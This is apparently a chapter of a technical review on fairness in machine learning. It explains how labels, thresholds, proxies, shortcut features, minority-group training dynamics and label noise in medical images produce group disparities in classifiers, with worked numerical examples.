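Predictions lie between 0 and 1, so the bracket cannot exceed 1 in absolute value and the disparity cannot grow. But a model can avoid increasing the disparity without satisfying separation. With squared error, the hiring-test model leaves the disparity unchanged but violates separation. Women who pass the test have a lower average score than men who pass it, because the women are more likely to be statisticians.

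### Which graphs permit an introduced disparity

Ashurst and colleagues prove two criteria that a developer can check on a graph without knowing the probabilities. The general criterion, which covers every loss function, is whether any feature is both associated with A and *requisite*, meaning that it can help to predict the label even when the model already has all the other features. If there is no such feature, at least one best predictor introduces no disparity. If there is one, then for some choice of loss and probabilities every best predictor introduces a disparity.

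Without such a feature, the disparity in the predictions cannot be larger than the disparity in the labels. A best predictor can ignore every feature that is not requisite without predicting any worse. If the remaining features have no association with A, the predictor's average prediction is the same in both groups, so the disparity in its predictions is zero.

To prove the converse, they construct suitable probabilities for each possible kind of graph. In the simplest construction, a feature copies A exactly, and the chance of a positive label is 51% in the first group and 49% in the second. Under zero-one loss, the best predictor then predicts a positive label for everyone in the first group and a negative label for everyone in the second.

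Another of their constructions starts from labels with no disparity. Suppose that 60% of each group has a positive label, and that the feature reveals the label perfectly in one group but is noise in the other. The best predictor classifies everyone in the first group correctly, so 60% of them receive a yes. In the second group it can only guess the more common label, so everyone receives a yes. The 40-point gap comes entirely from unequal information. A program that sees very blurred animals outputs a dog every time for the same reason, but here guessing happens to favour the group about which less is known.

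Almost any useful feature in hiring or lending has some association with sex or race, so the general criterion rarely rules anything out. The other criterion is stricter and applies to *P-admissible* losses, those for which the average label given the features is a best prediction. Squared error and cross-entropy both qualify. With such a loss, an introduced disparity also requires that A is not among the features and that knowing A could improve the prediction. The proof is one line:

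E[Ŷ | a] = E[ E[Y | features] | a ] = E[ E[Y | features, a] | a ] = E[Y | a]

The first step uses the definition of a P-admissible loss, and the last uses the fact that averaging the averages within a group gives the group's average. The middle step is valid if A is already a feature or adds no information about the label. In the hiring-test example, A adds none because male and female mathematicians pass at the same rate, which is why squared error did not change the disparity.

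Meeting a criterion shows only that an introduced disparity is possible. To see how often one occurs, Ashurst and colleagues generated random causal models with six variables, taking 1,000 that met each criterion. Introduced total variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the models that met the general criterion, under zero-one loss, and in 16% of those that met the stricter criterion, under a P-admissible loss. They describe this as a large proportion, though it is a minority and one percentage point is a low threshold. The simulation shows that the examples are not isolated cases, but it gives little idea of how common such cases are in practice, because random probabilities probably don't resemble those in hiring or medicine.

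### Fair labels and a biased feature

Squared error does introduce a disparity in another of their examples, where a model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course. Half the men and half the women have high musical aptitude. In the final test, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of low-aptitude students pass, so half of each sex passes and the labels have no disparity. The model's only feature is the result of a biased initial test. All high-aptitude men pass this test, but 10% of high-aptitude women fail it. Among low-aptitude students of either sex, 5% pass it.

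The initial test therefore passes 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women. Of those who pass it, 95% have high aptitude, so the chance that someone who passes the initial test also passes the final one is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. The same calculation gives 0.095 for those who fail. Under squared error, the gap in average predictions is 0.05 × (0.905 − 0.095), or about 0.04. Under zero-one loss, the model repeats the initial result, so the gap is 0.05.

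Knowing a student's sex would improve these predictions, because a woman who fails the initial test may have high aptitude but a man who fails it cannot. If the developer adds sex as a feature, the best predictions under squared error are as follows.

| | Share of that sex | Prediction, sex unknown | Prediction, sex known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who pass the initial test | 47.5% | 0.905 | 0.903 |
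| Women who fail it | 52.5% | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Men who pass it | 52.5% | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Men who fail it | 47.5% | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Average for women | | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| Average for men | | 0.520 | 0.500 |

Ashurst and colleagues' table has 0.01 for men who fail, which must be a slip. All of those men have low aptitude, so they pass the final test 5% of the time. With 0.01, the men's average would be 0.481, and adding sex would not close the gap.

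Like the red-car example of Kusner and colleagues, this result is a reason not to hide the protected attribute from a model. That example relied on linear relationships, but Ashurst and colleagues prove that the correction also works for nonlinear ones, as long as the loss is P-admissible and the model is the best predictor.

Knowing sex slightly lowers the prediction for women who passed the initial test, from 0.905 to 0.903, because a pass is slightly weaker evidence of aptitude in a woman. Ashurst and colleagues concede that high-aptitude women who passed might think this unfair. A bigger concern is that low-aptitude women gain far more than high-aptitude women. Their average prediction rises by 0.039, compared with only 0.002, because the increase goes to women who failed the initial test, and about nine in ten of them have low aptitude. Although the group averages are now equal, the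 high-aptitude women whom the biased test wrongly failed gain little. Their prediction rises from 0.095 to 0.136, when their real chance of passing the final test is 0.95.

Using a cutoff also removes the correction. If the school admits everyone whose prediction is at least one half, it admits exactly the students who passed the initial test, whether or not the model knows their sex, and the gap stays at 5 points. Admitting each student with a probability equal to their prediction would give both sexes a 50% admission rate, but it would raise the share of wrong decisions from 9.5% to 17%.

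Both the causal and optimisation accounts can explain this gap. On the causal account, the gap comes from the arrow from sex to the initial test. This is a presentation disparity, and a fair initial test would remove the gap under either loss. On the optimisation account, the whole 4-point gap is in the objective term, because the two groups have equal aptitude and equal labels. A change of features removes it without changing the test. Which account is more useful probably depends on who is using it, as the music school can replace the test, but a company that supplies the model can only choose its inputs. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) contains a similar case, in which a model that predicts arrogance from whether someone holds a leadership position produces a gender gap that is absent from the label.

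Adding the protected attribute helps here, closing a gap of 4 points, because the labels are fair. In the earlier hiring example, where ratings favoured men by 10 points, it would widen the gap. The best predictor under squared error would have a gap of about 5.4 points using only experience and age (assuming that these are unrelated within each sex). Adding sex would raise the gap to the full 10 points, including the 5 direct ones. The developer therefore has to judge whether the labels are fair, and introduced total variation cannot help with that, because it is measured against the labels.

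### An unfair effect on a path that looks fair

The extra 0.4 points in that calculation come from raters' bias that the model has picked up through experience and age. In a further example from Ashurst and colleagues, this kind of leakage is the whole problem. A model is trained to imitate the scores that human reviewers give to résumés. The reviewers value maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points, but unfairly add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. The model's only input is the degree. Four fifths of the mathematicians are men and four fifths of the statisticians are women.

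Under squared error, the best prediction for a mathematician is 5 + 0.8 − 0.2, or 5.6, and for a statistician it is 4.4. The model predicts a lower score for statisticians because women tend to have a statistics degree, even though no reviewer thought less of the subject.

An auditor could easily miss this. The model's only path from sex to score runs through the degree, which the auditor may consider a legitimate criterion, as many people consider the choice of department at Berkeley. The overall disparity is also smaller in the predictions, which average 5.36 for men and 4.64 for women, than in the reviewers' scores, which average 6 and 4. Introduced total variation is therefore negative, at −1.28.

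To detect the problem, Ashurst and colleagues compare the labels and the predictions one path at a time. A *path-specific introduced effect* is the size of the effect along a set of paths to the prediction, minus the size of the effect along the corresponding paths to the label. If the degree alone changed from the women's pattern to the men's, the reviewers' scores would not change, but the predictions would rise by 0.6 × (5.6 − 4.4), or 0.72. The path through the degree therefore has an introduced effect of 0.72, even though the model reduces the disparity overall.

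The same thing can happen when nobody has discriminated. Suppose the reviewers reward coding experience, which is relevant to the job, and more of the men have it. If the model's inputs don't include coding experience, it will again use the degree as a stand-in for being male, and a female statistician who codes well will get a lower score because she resembles women who don't. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that introduced effects can help identify harmful proxies. Earlier work had defined discrimination by proxy without explaining how to tell whether a variable is such a proxy.

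The example illustrates a problem with some causal remedies. Suppose a developer considers the direct effect of sex unfair and prevents the model from reproducing it, but leaves the path through the degree alone because they consider that path fair. The effect may then move to the degree path. If the model sees sex, it predicts 6 for every man and 4 for every woman, whatever their degree, so the full 2-point gap appears on the direct path, where an auditor can find it. Hiding sex makes the average gap smaller but its source harder to see.

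The graphical condition for an introduced effect resembles the general criterion. A set of paths can carry an introduced effect if it includes a path from A through a requisite feature to the prediction. Ashurst and colleagues say it is an open question whether a P-admissible loss narrows this condition for realistic sets of paths.

### Each path before and after the threshold

In the hiring-test example, the scores are faithful to the labels and the cutoff adds disparity, while in the degree example the scores themselves add it because they are distorted. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) isolates the cutoff's contribution. Let S be a score between 0 and 1, and let Ŷ be 1 if S is at least the threshold t and 0 otherwise. The *margin complement* is Ŷ − S, the amount by which rounding raises or lowers a person's score.

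They illustrate it with a company whose managers used to hire 51% of men and 49% of women, and which now uses a model that knows only an applicant's sex. The model's best scores are 0.51 for men and 0.49 for women. With a threshold of one half, the company hires every man and no women, which raises the disparity from 2 percentage points to 100. The margin complement is +0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman, so 98 of the 100 points come from rounding the scores to 0 or 1.

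Rounding can also shrink a disparity. If all men scored 0.9 and all women 0.6, everyone would pass and the 30-point gap would vanish. Rounding can even create a disparity where the average scores are equal. If all women score 0.5, while half the men score 0.3 and half 0.7, then all of the women and half of the men pass. For this reason, Plečko and Bareinboim warn that a fairness guarantee for a score may not hold for decisions based on it.

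The margin complement divides each causal effect in two. For every person, the decision equals the score plus the margin complement. This is true in the actual world, and also in any hypothetical one where someone has changed the person's sex or experience. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the direct, indirect and spurious effects are all differences between averages, so

direct effect on Ŷ = direct effect on S + direct effect on (Ŷ − S)

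and likewise for the indirect and spurious effects. Adding up the three lines gives the full disparity in the decisions. The formulas in *Mind the Gap* average the direct and indirect effects over one group instead of over everyone, but this makes no difference where there are no confounders.

Plečko and Bareinboim then prove that the effects on the score equal the effects on the outcome, path by path, if two conditions hold. The standard fairness model must be correct, including its assumption that there are no hidden common causes, and the score must be the best predictor under squared error, with the protected attribute, the mediators and the confounders all among its features. All the disparity in the score is then inherited from the outcome, and all the disparity in the margin complement comes from rounding. The proof works because the best predictor equals the average outcome for each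 combination of features. Without hidden common causes, this is also the average outcome that would follow from setting the features to those values. The effects on the score and on the outcome are therefore averages of the same numbers with the same weights.

The degree example shows why the protected attribute has to be an input to the model. Sex affects the reviewers' scores only directly, by 2 points, but it affects the predictions only through the degree, by 0.72 points. An analyst who assumed that the model had inherited this effect from the reviewers' scores would wrongly conclude that the reviewers had penalised statistics.

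A threshold can change the balance between paths as well as the total. Suppose that an applicant's score is

S = 0.1 + 0.02 × A + 0.5 × W

where A is 1 for men and W is 1 for people with laboratory experience. Half the women and 60% of the men have experience. The average score is 0.42 for men and 0.35 for women. Of this 7-point gap, 2 points are direct and 5 (0.5 × 0.1) are indirect. With a threshold of one half, people with experience score at least 0.6 and pass, and people without it score at most 0.12 and fail. An applicant's sex no longer matters except through experience. The direct effect falls from 2 points to zero, and the indirect effect doubles to 10, because 10 percentage points more men than women have experience.

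If the employer raises the threshold to 0.61, experienced men (0.62) pass and experienced women (0.60) do not. The direct effect is now 50 points, because half the women have experience and would pass if scored as men.

| Effect (points) | Score | Decisions, threshold 0.5 | Decisions, threshold 0.61 | Decisions, threshold 0.5, experience measured in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 0 | 50 | 4 |
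| Indirect | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 60 | 14 |

In the last column, experience is a continuous quantity. Women's values of W are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and men's between 0.1 and 1.1, so the average scores are the same as before. Plečko and Bareinboim's example with a mediator appears to work only if the mediator is continuous, as it is here. In their example, W records whether an applicant has a doctorate, A adds α to the score, a doctorate adds β, and the share of men with a doctorate exceeds the share of women by λ. Both the preprint and the published version give the disparity in decisions as α/β + λ, which would be 14 points here. That formula is right if the mediator is continuous. But people either have a doctorate or don't, so a threshold of one half gives only λ, or 10 points (unless α is very large). The mistake doesn't affect their theorems, but it does undermine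 their conclusion from the example that the cutoff always enlarges the direct effect, because with a doctorate the cutoff removes that effect.

The columns differ because the number of people close to the threshold differs. Treating women as men would raise each woman's score by 0.02, which changes the decision only for women who were less than 0.02 short. No women are that close when the threshold is 0.5 and experience is yes-or-no, 4% are when experience is continuous, and half are when the threshold is 0.61. The jump from 2 points to 100 is the extreme case, in which every woman is just below the threshold and every man just above it. This requires a model whose only information about applicants is their sex. Richer features spread the scores out, and a perfect predictor's scores are already 0 or 1, so thresholding doesn't change them. Large amplification is therefore most likely where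 predictions are poor and many scores are close to the threshold.

Plečko and Bareinboim attribute the margin complement to "the optimization procedure". The phrase is misleading, because rounding does not depend on how the training algorithm found its solution, and an employer can change the threshold without retraining the model. They also show that giving the two groups different thresholds adds a new direct effect of A on the decision and leaves the other paths unchanged. They apply their decomposition to hospital, court and salary records, and propose that regulators decide separately whether a legitimate path may carry the extra disparity from rounding. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to language models, replacing real-world mechanisms one at a time with the model's own.

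All of these results concern best predictors, and Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model may fall far short of one. Plečko and Bareinboim deal with this by adding a third contribution to each path, the effect of A on the actual score minus its effect on the best score. This difference measures how much disparity imperfect training has added along the path, but calculating it requires the best score, which in practice can only be estimated by training another model.

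## Theory: how training falls short of the best predictor, and for whom

A trained model may serve two groups unequally even when the best predictor would serve them equally well. The researchers in this section mostly study *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. *Stochastic* gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from only a few examples. An *epoch* is one pass through the training data.

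### A model that neglects a perfect feature

The usual explanation of shortcuts is that they improve predictions on the training data. This does not explain why models that detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities rely partly on gender. Most of the blond people in the photographs are women, but the hair is visible and settles the label, so the best predictor ignores gender. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced the problem with artificial data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and 300 features:

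x = (B × s, y, δ₁, …, δ₂₉₈)

The shortcut s equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise. The second feature is a copy of the label. The δs are random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. B is set to 10, making the shortcut ten times as large as the second feature, to reflect the common finding that networks learn shortcuts first.

They trained a linear model, f(x) = w · x, on 1,000 examples with ρ = 0.9, and tested it on 1,000 with ρ = 0.1. The loss was cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))). A model that used only the second feature would have made no mistakes. The trained model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, and its test accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 epochs. Its training loss was around one billionth, so optimisation had not stalled.

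Puli and colleagues call the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label the *shortcut group*, and the rest the *leftover group*. Test accuracy was about 90% in the shortcut group and 30% in the leftover group. The model had learned the leftover training examples by memorising their noise, which did not help it classify new ones.

Suppose y records whether a job candidate is suitable and s whether the candidate is a man. With ρ = 0.9, 90% of the men and 10% of the women are suitable. A model with the accuracies just given would pass 88% of new male candidates and 12% of new female ones. This gap of 76 points is slightly smaller than the 80 points in the labels, so an auditor who compared pass rates would find no disparity introduced by the model. But the model would reject 70% of suitable women and only 10% of suitable men. The best predictor would reject no suitable candidates, so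 training accounts for the whole difference in these rejection rates. This is why most of the theories here compare groups' accuracy or loss instead of their average predictions.

### Why a large margin favours the shortcut

The classification margin of an example is y × f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights even after the model classifies every training example correctly. The examples with the smallest margins contribute most to the remaining loss, so the weights of a linear model gradually approach the *max-margin* direction. This is the direction of the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

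A model that relies on the shortcut can achieve those margins with much smaller weights. An invented example has 3,000 noise features and about 1,000 training examples, 10 of them in the leftover group.

| Rule | Margin, shortcut group | Margin, leftover group | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 on the perfect feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of 0.2 on the shortcut, tiny weights on the noise | about 2 | about 2 | about 0.09 |

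The weight of 0.2 on the shortcut adds 2 to the margins in the shortcut group and subtracts 2 from those in the leftover group. To raise the leftover margins, the second rule multiplies each leftover example's noise by its label, adds up the results, and uses a small multiple of the total as its noise weights. Each leftover example's margin rises by about 4 because its own noise is part of that total and matches across all 3,000 features. Other examples' noise matches the weights only by chance, so their margins typically change by about 0.2.

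Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution gives the shortcut more influence than the perfect feature if the leftover group is less than a tenth of the sample, there are enough noise features relative to the number of leftover examples, and B is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. Without the noise features the effect disappears, because only the perfect feature can then classify the leftover examples correctly. Much more data would also remove it, because there would be too many leftover examples to memorise.

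### Losses that control the margin

When there are more examples than features, a linear model can give every example in these data the same margin only by using the perfect feature alone. Puli and colleagues therefore tried four *margin-control* losses, which stop decreasing once the margin is large enough. The simplest, spectral decoupling, adds a multiple of f(x)² to cross-entropy. Another follows cross-entropy up to a chosen margin and then rises as its mirror image.

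They tested neural networks on three standard datasets. In CelebA, the task is to detect blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions certain demographic groups. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, where each group is a combination of label and shortcut. The first figure in each cell is for settings chosen using validation examples with known groups, and the second is for settings chosen without group information.

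| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Damped margin | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Mirrored loss | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |

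Just Train Twice, an older method, trains one model to find probable leftover examples and then gives them more weight when training a second model. Without group information, it did worse than plain cross-entropy on two of the three datasets, while all four margin-control losses did better on all three.

Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the CelebA result for cross-entropy with group information varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Changing only the learning rate and weight decay, which set the size of each step and the pull towards small weights, moved that result by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think, plausibly, that large values of these settings also keep margins from growing, so part of the benefit may be available without a new loss. The theorems are about linear models, so the improvement in deep networks supports the margin explanation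 without proving it. The groups also vary in social importance, since misclassifying a landbird on a lake wrongs nobody, while a filter that treats mentions of a minority as toxic could silence people.

### Where the margin explanation stops

Margins aren't the only cause of reliance on shortcuts. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained with squared error, which penalises margins above 1 as well as below it. Their data form clusters, and the examples that fit the shortcut make up the largest ones. When the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the weight in the direction of a cluster has size

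π m / (v + π m²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and v = 0.1, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.9 and a cluster with 10% gets 0.5. If v is only 0.001, the weights are 0.999 and 0.990. The advantage of large clusters therefore disappears when the examples within each cluster are nearly identical.

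Lim and colleagues also prove that, as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, the relative weights approach those under squared error, so controlling the margin cannot remove this bias. It does work in the data of Puli and colleagues, because one feature there copies the label exactly and a linear model can reach zero squared error with that feature alone. More data would not help with the clusters either, since the formula already gives the best linear model for the whole distribution, but a more flexible model might.

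More flexible models can also be more biased towards features that are easy to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. In the paper's synthetic data, linear models relied on the more available feature barely more than the optimal classifier did. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units created a clear bias towards that feature, and adding more layers increased the bias. ResNet-18, an image network, showed the same tendency with pictures of a coloured circle and square. It relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better.

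Linear models showed almost no bias in these experiments, which seems to contradict the result of Puli and colleagues. The results probably differ because the inputs here were combinations of just two underlying features, which left no separate noise for a linear model to memorise.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) show in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a nonlinear network can fail without memorising anything. They study two-layer networks that receive new examples at every training step. The label is +1 if two yes-or-no features differ and −1 if they match, so neither feature is informative by itself. A third feature, the shortcut, agrees with the label except in a minority of examples. They prove that, if this minority is small enough, accuracy tends to 100% in the majority and zero in the minority as the number of input features grows. This happens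 even with training that would be enough to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

The weights on the shortcut and on the true rule both grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut has a large head start. Once the shortcut classifies the majority examples with large margins, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the weights on the true rule nearly stop growing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) similarly analyses the first steps of training, in which the minority's loss rises while the majority's falls.

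The proof requires the minority's share, λ, to shrink towards zero as the number of input features grows. If λ stays fixed, the shortcut stops growing when the model's confidence in it matches its reliability, and the minority's errors keep pushing the model towards the true rule. In simulations with a large enough minority, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly, though some of its units still encoded the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that in a simplified network with one unit, the weight on the true rule then grows at the rate

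2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ)

If that weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units of training time when the minority is 10% of the data, 59 when it is 1%, and 404 when it is 0.1%. If a developer stopped training at 50 units, the model would mostly follow the true rule in the first case and the shortcut in the other two.

The choice of training algorithm also matters, but its effect is not consistent. According to *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), plain gradient descent tends to find a straight decision boundary, while Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, finds a curved one closer to the best predictor and copes better with shortcuts. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) find that Muon, a newer and faster method, also lacks gradient descent's preference for simple solutions, but they warn that this may make it more prone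 to fit spurious features. Whether a preference for simplicity helps probably depends on whether the shortcut or the true rule is simpler. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), SGD had smaller accuracy gaps than Adam on CelebA, while Adam did better on Fitz17k, a set of photographs of skin conditions. *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of training, argues that no theory yet predicts a model's biases from its data, so developers must rely on trial and error.

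### When a minority adds little to the loss

A group can lose out without any shortcut, simply because it is small. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, split the average loss into two parts:

L(θ) = L_maj(θ) + L_min(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights. Each part adds up the losses in one group and divides by the size of the whole sample, so a group with 3% of the examples has 3% of the influence. A *stereotypical predictor* is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of L_maj is zero, so training on the majority alone would stop there. A *representative predictor* is a setting at which the gradient of the full loss L is zero.

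Bachoc and colleagues prove that if the minority's part of the loss is small and smooth enough, these predictors come in pairs, and the distance between the two members of a pair is at most

4τ/δ

where τ is an upper limit on the slope and curvature of the minority's loss, and δ is a lower limit on the curvature of the majority's loss near its flat points. A smaller minority means a smaller τ and so a shorter distance.

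Training can take a long time to move from the stereotypical predictor to the best one, even when the two are close. At the stereotypical predictor, the majority's gradient is zero, so only the minority's examples move the weights, and the slope they contribute is at most τ. Training needs at least log(1/ε)/Λ units of time to cover all but a fraction ε of the distance, where Λ is an upper limit on the curvature of the full loss. If Λ is 1 and the step size is 0.01, covering 99% of the distance takes at least about 460 steps.

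This bound does not depend on the size of the minority. In the simplest example, shrinking the minority reduces both the size of the steps and the distance to cover by nearly the same proportion. The bound therefore explains why catching up is slow, but not why it is slower for rarer groups.

Reaching the representative predictor does not always help the minority much, either. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, L_maj is θ²/2 and L_min is 0.01 × (θ − 1)²/2. The majority's best value is 0 and the minority's is 1, but the representative predictor is at 0.0099. Moving there from 0 reduces the minority's loss by only 2%. Longer training helps more when the model is flexible enough to fit both groups, unless the majority's solution already fits the minority.

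A large image network can be flexible enough. Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish two classes of small photographs, with about 3% of the examples in the minority. They first trained it on the majority alone until it reached a stereotypical predictor, then continued with all the data. Averaged over 30 runs, it needed 469 more epochs to reach the representative predictor, although its weights changed by only about 0.6% of their overall size.

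From this deliberately unlucky starting point, the network needed 600 epochs to classify 99% of the minority's training examples correctly. From an ordinary random start, it needed only 140. A developer who stopped when *overall* accuracy reached 99% would have stopped after 100. Waiting for the minority in this test would therefore realistically take about 40% more training, rather than the fivefold increase suggested by the unlucky start.

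Other datasets gave very different figures. Bachoc and colleagues measured how much longer the minority took than the whole sample to reach 90% training accuracy. Bluish satellite images took 45% longer and high-income women in American census records took 416% longer, though each group made up about 3% of its dataset. In a ten-class image task where they kept only 1% of one class's pictures, that class took 292% longer with ResNet-18 and 145% longer with the larger ResNet-101. The delay disappeared when they kept 80% of that class's pictures.

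The census example is the only one about people, and its minority, high-income women, is defined partly by the label. Most women in such records have low incomes, so a model that uses sex as a shortcut will at first misclassify high-income women. The 416% figure shows how long that mistake can last, but not how long a model takes to become accurate for women in general.

### One model for two groups, or two models

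Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, though they warn that very large models may pick up spurious correlations. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) find conditions in which both recommendations increase the disparity. They study *ridge regression*, which fits a linear model by minimising squared error plus a penalty on large weights. They vary the model's size by passing the features through a random projection. Their formulas for each group's test error become exact as the numbers of features, examples and parameters grow in proportion.

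Under one definition, a model that serves two groups amplifies bias if the gap in test error between them is larger than it would be if each group had its own model. This can happen even if the groups are the same size and there are no shortcuts.

In the case used to study training time, which has three features for every four examples, the joint model generally amplified the gap if it had more parameters than examples and reduced it if it had fewer. A strong penalty made the joint model's gap nearly equal to the gap between the separate models. In ridge regression, training for longer has roughly the same effect as weakening the penalty, so longer training increased amplification in the large models and reduced the gap further in the small ones. The best stopping time therefore depends on the size of the model.

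Amplification varies unevenly with model size. The test error of such models peaks when they have just enough parameters to fit their training data exactly. Each separate model has only half the joint model's data, so its error peaks at half the size. When there are more features than examples, the joint model therefore looks relatively fair at that size, and amplification is worst at the joint model's own peak. Beyond that peak, a gap may remain however many parameters are added.

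Joint training can also reduce the gap between groups. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red. A joint network did almost equally well on both because colour was irrelevant to reading a digit, so it could learn from the cleaner red labels. In the theory too, the joint model's gap disappears if the groups have the same distribution of features and the same relation between features and labels.

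When the relations differ between groups, part of the gap would remain even with unlimited data. In one of their settings, the features vary twice as much in one group as in the other, and the groups follow different linear rules. With unlimited data, a separate model for each group would learn its rule exactly. A joint linear model would be a compromise between the rules, with an error, by my calculation, of 0.22 in the less variable group and 0.11 in the other. This limit comes from the model being linear, and a more flexible model could tell the groups apart by how much their features vary and apply the right rule to each.

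### The favoured group can change during training

The theories so far mostly compare where training ends with where it should have ended. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) calculates each group's loss throughout training, for a linear model trained by SGD with a new example at each step. Each group has its own centre, variance and labelling rule. During training, up to three properties of the groups determine in turn which group the model favours.

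| Stage | Which group the model favours | When this advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The larger group, if its examples are tightly clustered and mostly have the same label | The groups have the same centre |
| Middle | The group whose features vary more | The variances are equal |
| Late | The group with the larger product of its share of the data and its standard deviation | Both groups follow the same rule |

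In one of their examples, the first group has 75% of the data and a variance of 0.1, while the second has 25% and a variance of 0.5. The model favours the first group at the start. It then favours the second, because that group's greater variance makes the model learn its rule roughly twice as fast. Finally, it favours the first group again, because 0.75 × √0.1 (0.24) is greater than 0.25 × √0.5 (0.18). The early stage is very short here, with a timescale about a five-hundredth of that on which the model learns the groups' rules.

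Jain and colleagues also study a shortcut when both groups follow the same rule. The model relies on the shortcut at first, which makes it right about 90% of the time, and later stops using it almost completely. This differs from the result of Puli and colleagues because the model never sees an example twice, so memorising noise does not help it. It also differs from the result of LaBonte and Muthukumar because the true rule is linear, so it is as easy to represent as the shortcut.

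The lead also switches between groups in small neural networks. Jain and colleagues trained a two-layer network to detect whether a handwritten digit had been rotated, treating the digits 0–4 as one group and 5–9 as the other. They adjusted the groups' sizes, brightness and balance of labels, and the lead switched once or twice, as the theory predicted. With colour photographs, the network learned the brighter group faster, but the darker group eventually took the lead when it made up 80% of the data. The groups' shares of the data made almost no difference until late in training.

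Brightness is a convenient substitute for variance in pictures, but it is less clear what would serve as one in résumés, and nobody has shown that hiring models go through these stages. If they do, stopping training early to save money may also change which group the model favours, and collecting more data on the disadvantaged group may have little effect unless training runs long enough for the extra examples to matter.

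## Experiments on classifiers: changing the data or the training while holding the other fixed

If biased data and imperfect training can each make a model treat groups unequally, a researcher can measure either effect by changing one and holding the other fixed. In a data experiment, the researcher damages the training data in a known way, for example by giving some patients the wrong diagnosis, and trains the same network on the damaged and undamaged versions. In a training experiment, the researcher keeps the data the same and changes, for example, the network's size or the number of training steps.

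Both kinds of experiment normally need a test set that the researcher has not damaged. If the test labels had the same errors as the training labels, a model that reproduced the errors would appear accurate. Both also need repeated runs, because changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, can produce a different model.

### Mislabelling a quarter of one group's patients

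Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, used five medical image datasets. Some datasets record several protected attributes, which gave eleven pairs of dataset and attribute. For each pair, they relabelled a random 25% of one group's diseased images as healthy. This creates an annotation disparity, in which equally ill people get different labels. They trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on the original labels.

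The result depended on *subgroup separability*, how easily a classifier can tell from the image which group a patient belongs to. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier trained to recognise the group gives a higher score to a random member than to a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in one set of chest X-rays.

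The law of total probability shows why separability matters. For a scan x and a label y,

P(y | x) = P(y | x, A=0) × P(A=0 | x) + P(y | x, A=1) × P(A=1 | x)

Suppose the groups are equally large, and in each group 60% of patients with a certain type of scan have the disease. In the mislabelled group, a quarter of the patients with the disease are labelled healthy, so only 45% of patients with this type of scan have a positive label. If the scan reveals the patient's group, a perfect learner predicts 60% for one group and 45% for the other. With a threshold of 50%, it misses the disease only in the mislabelled group. If the scan doesn't reveal the group, the learner predicts the average, 52.5%, for both groups and still detects the disease.

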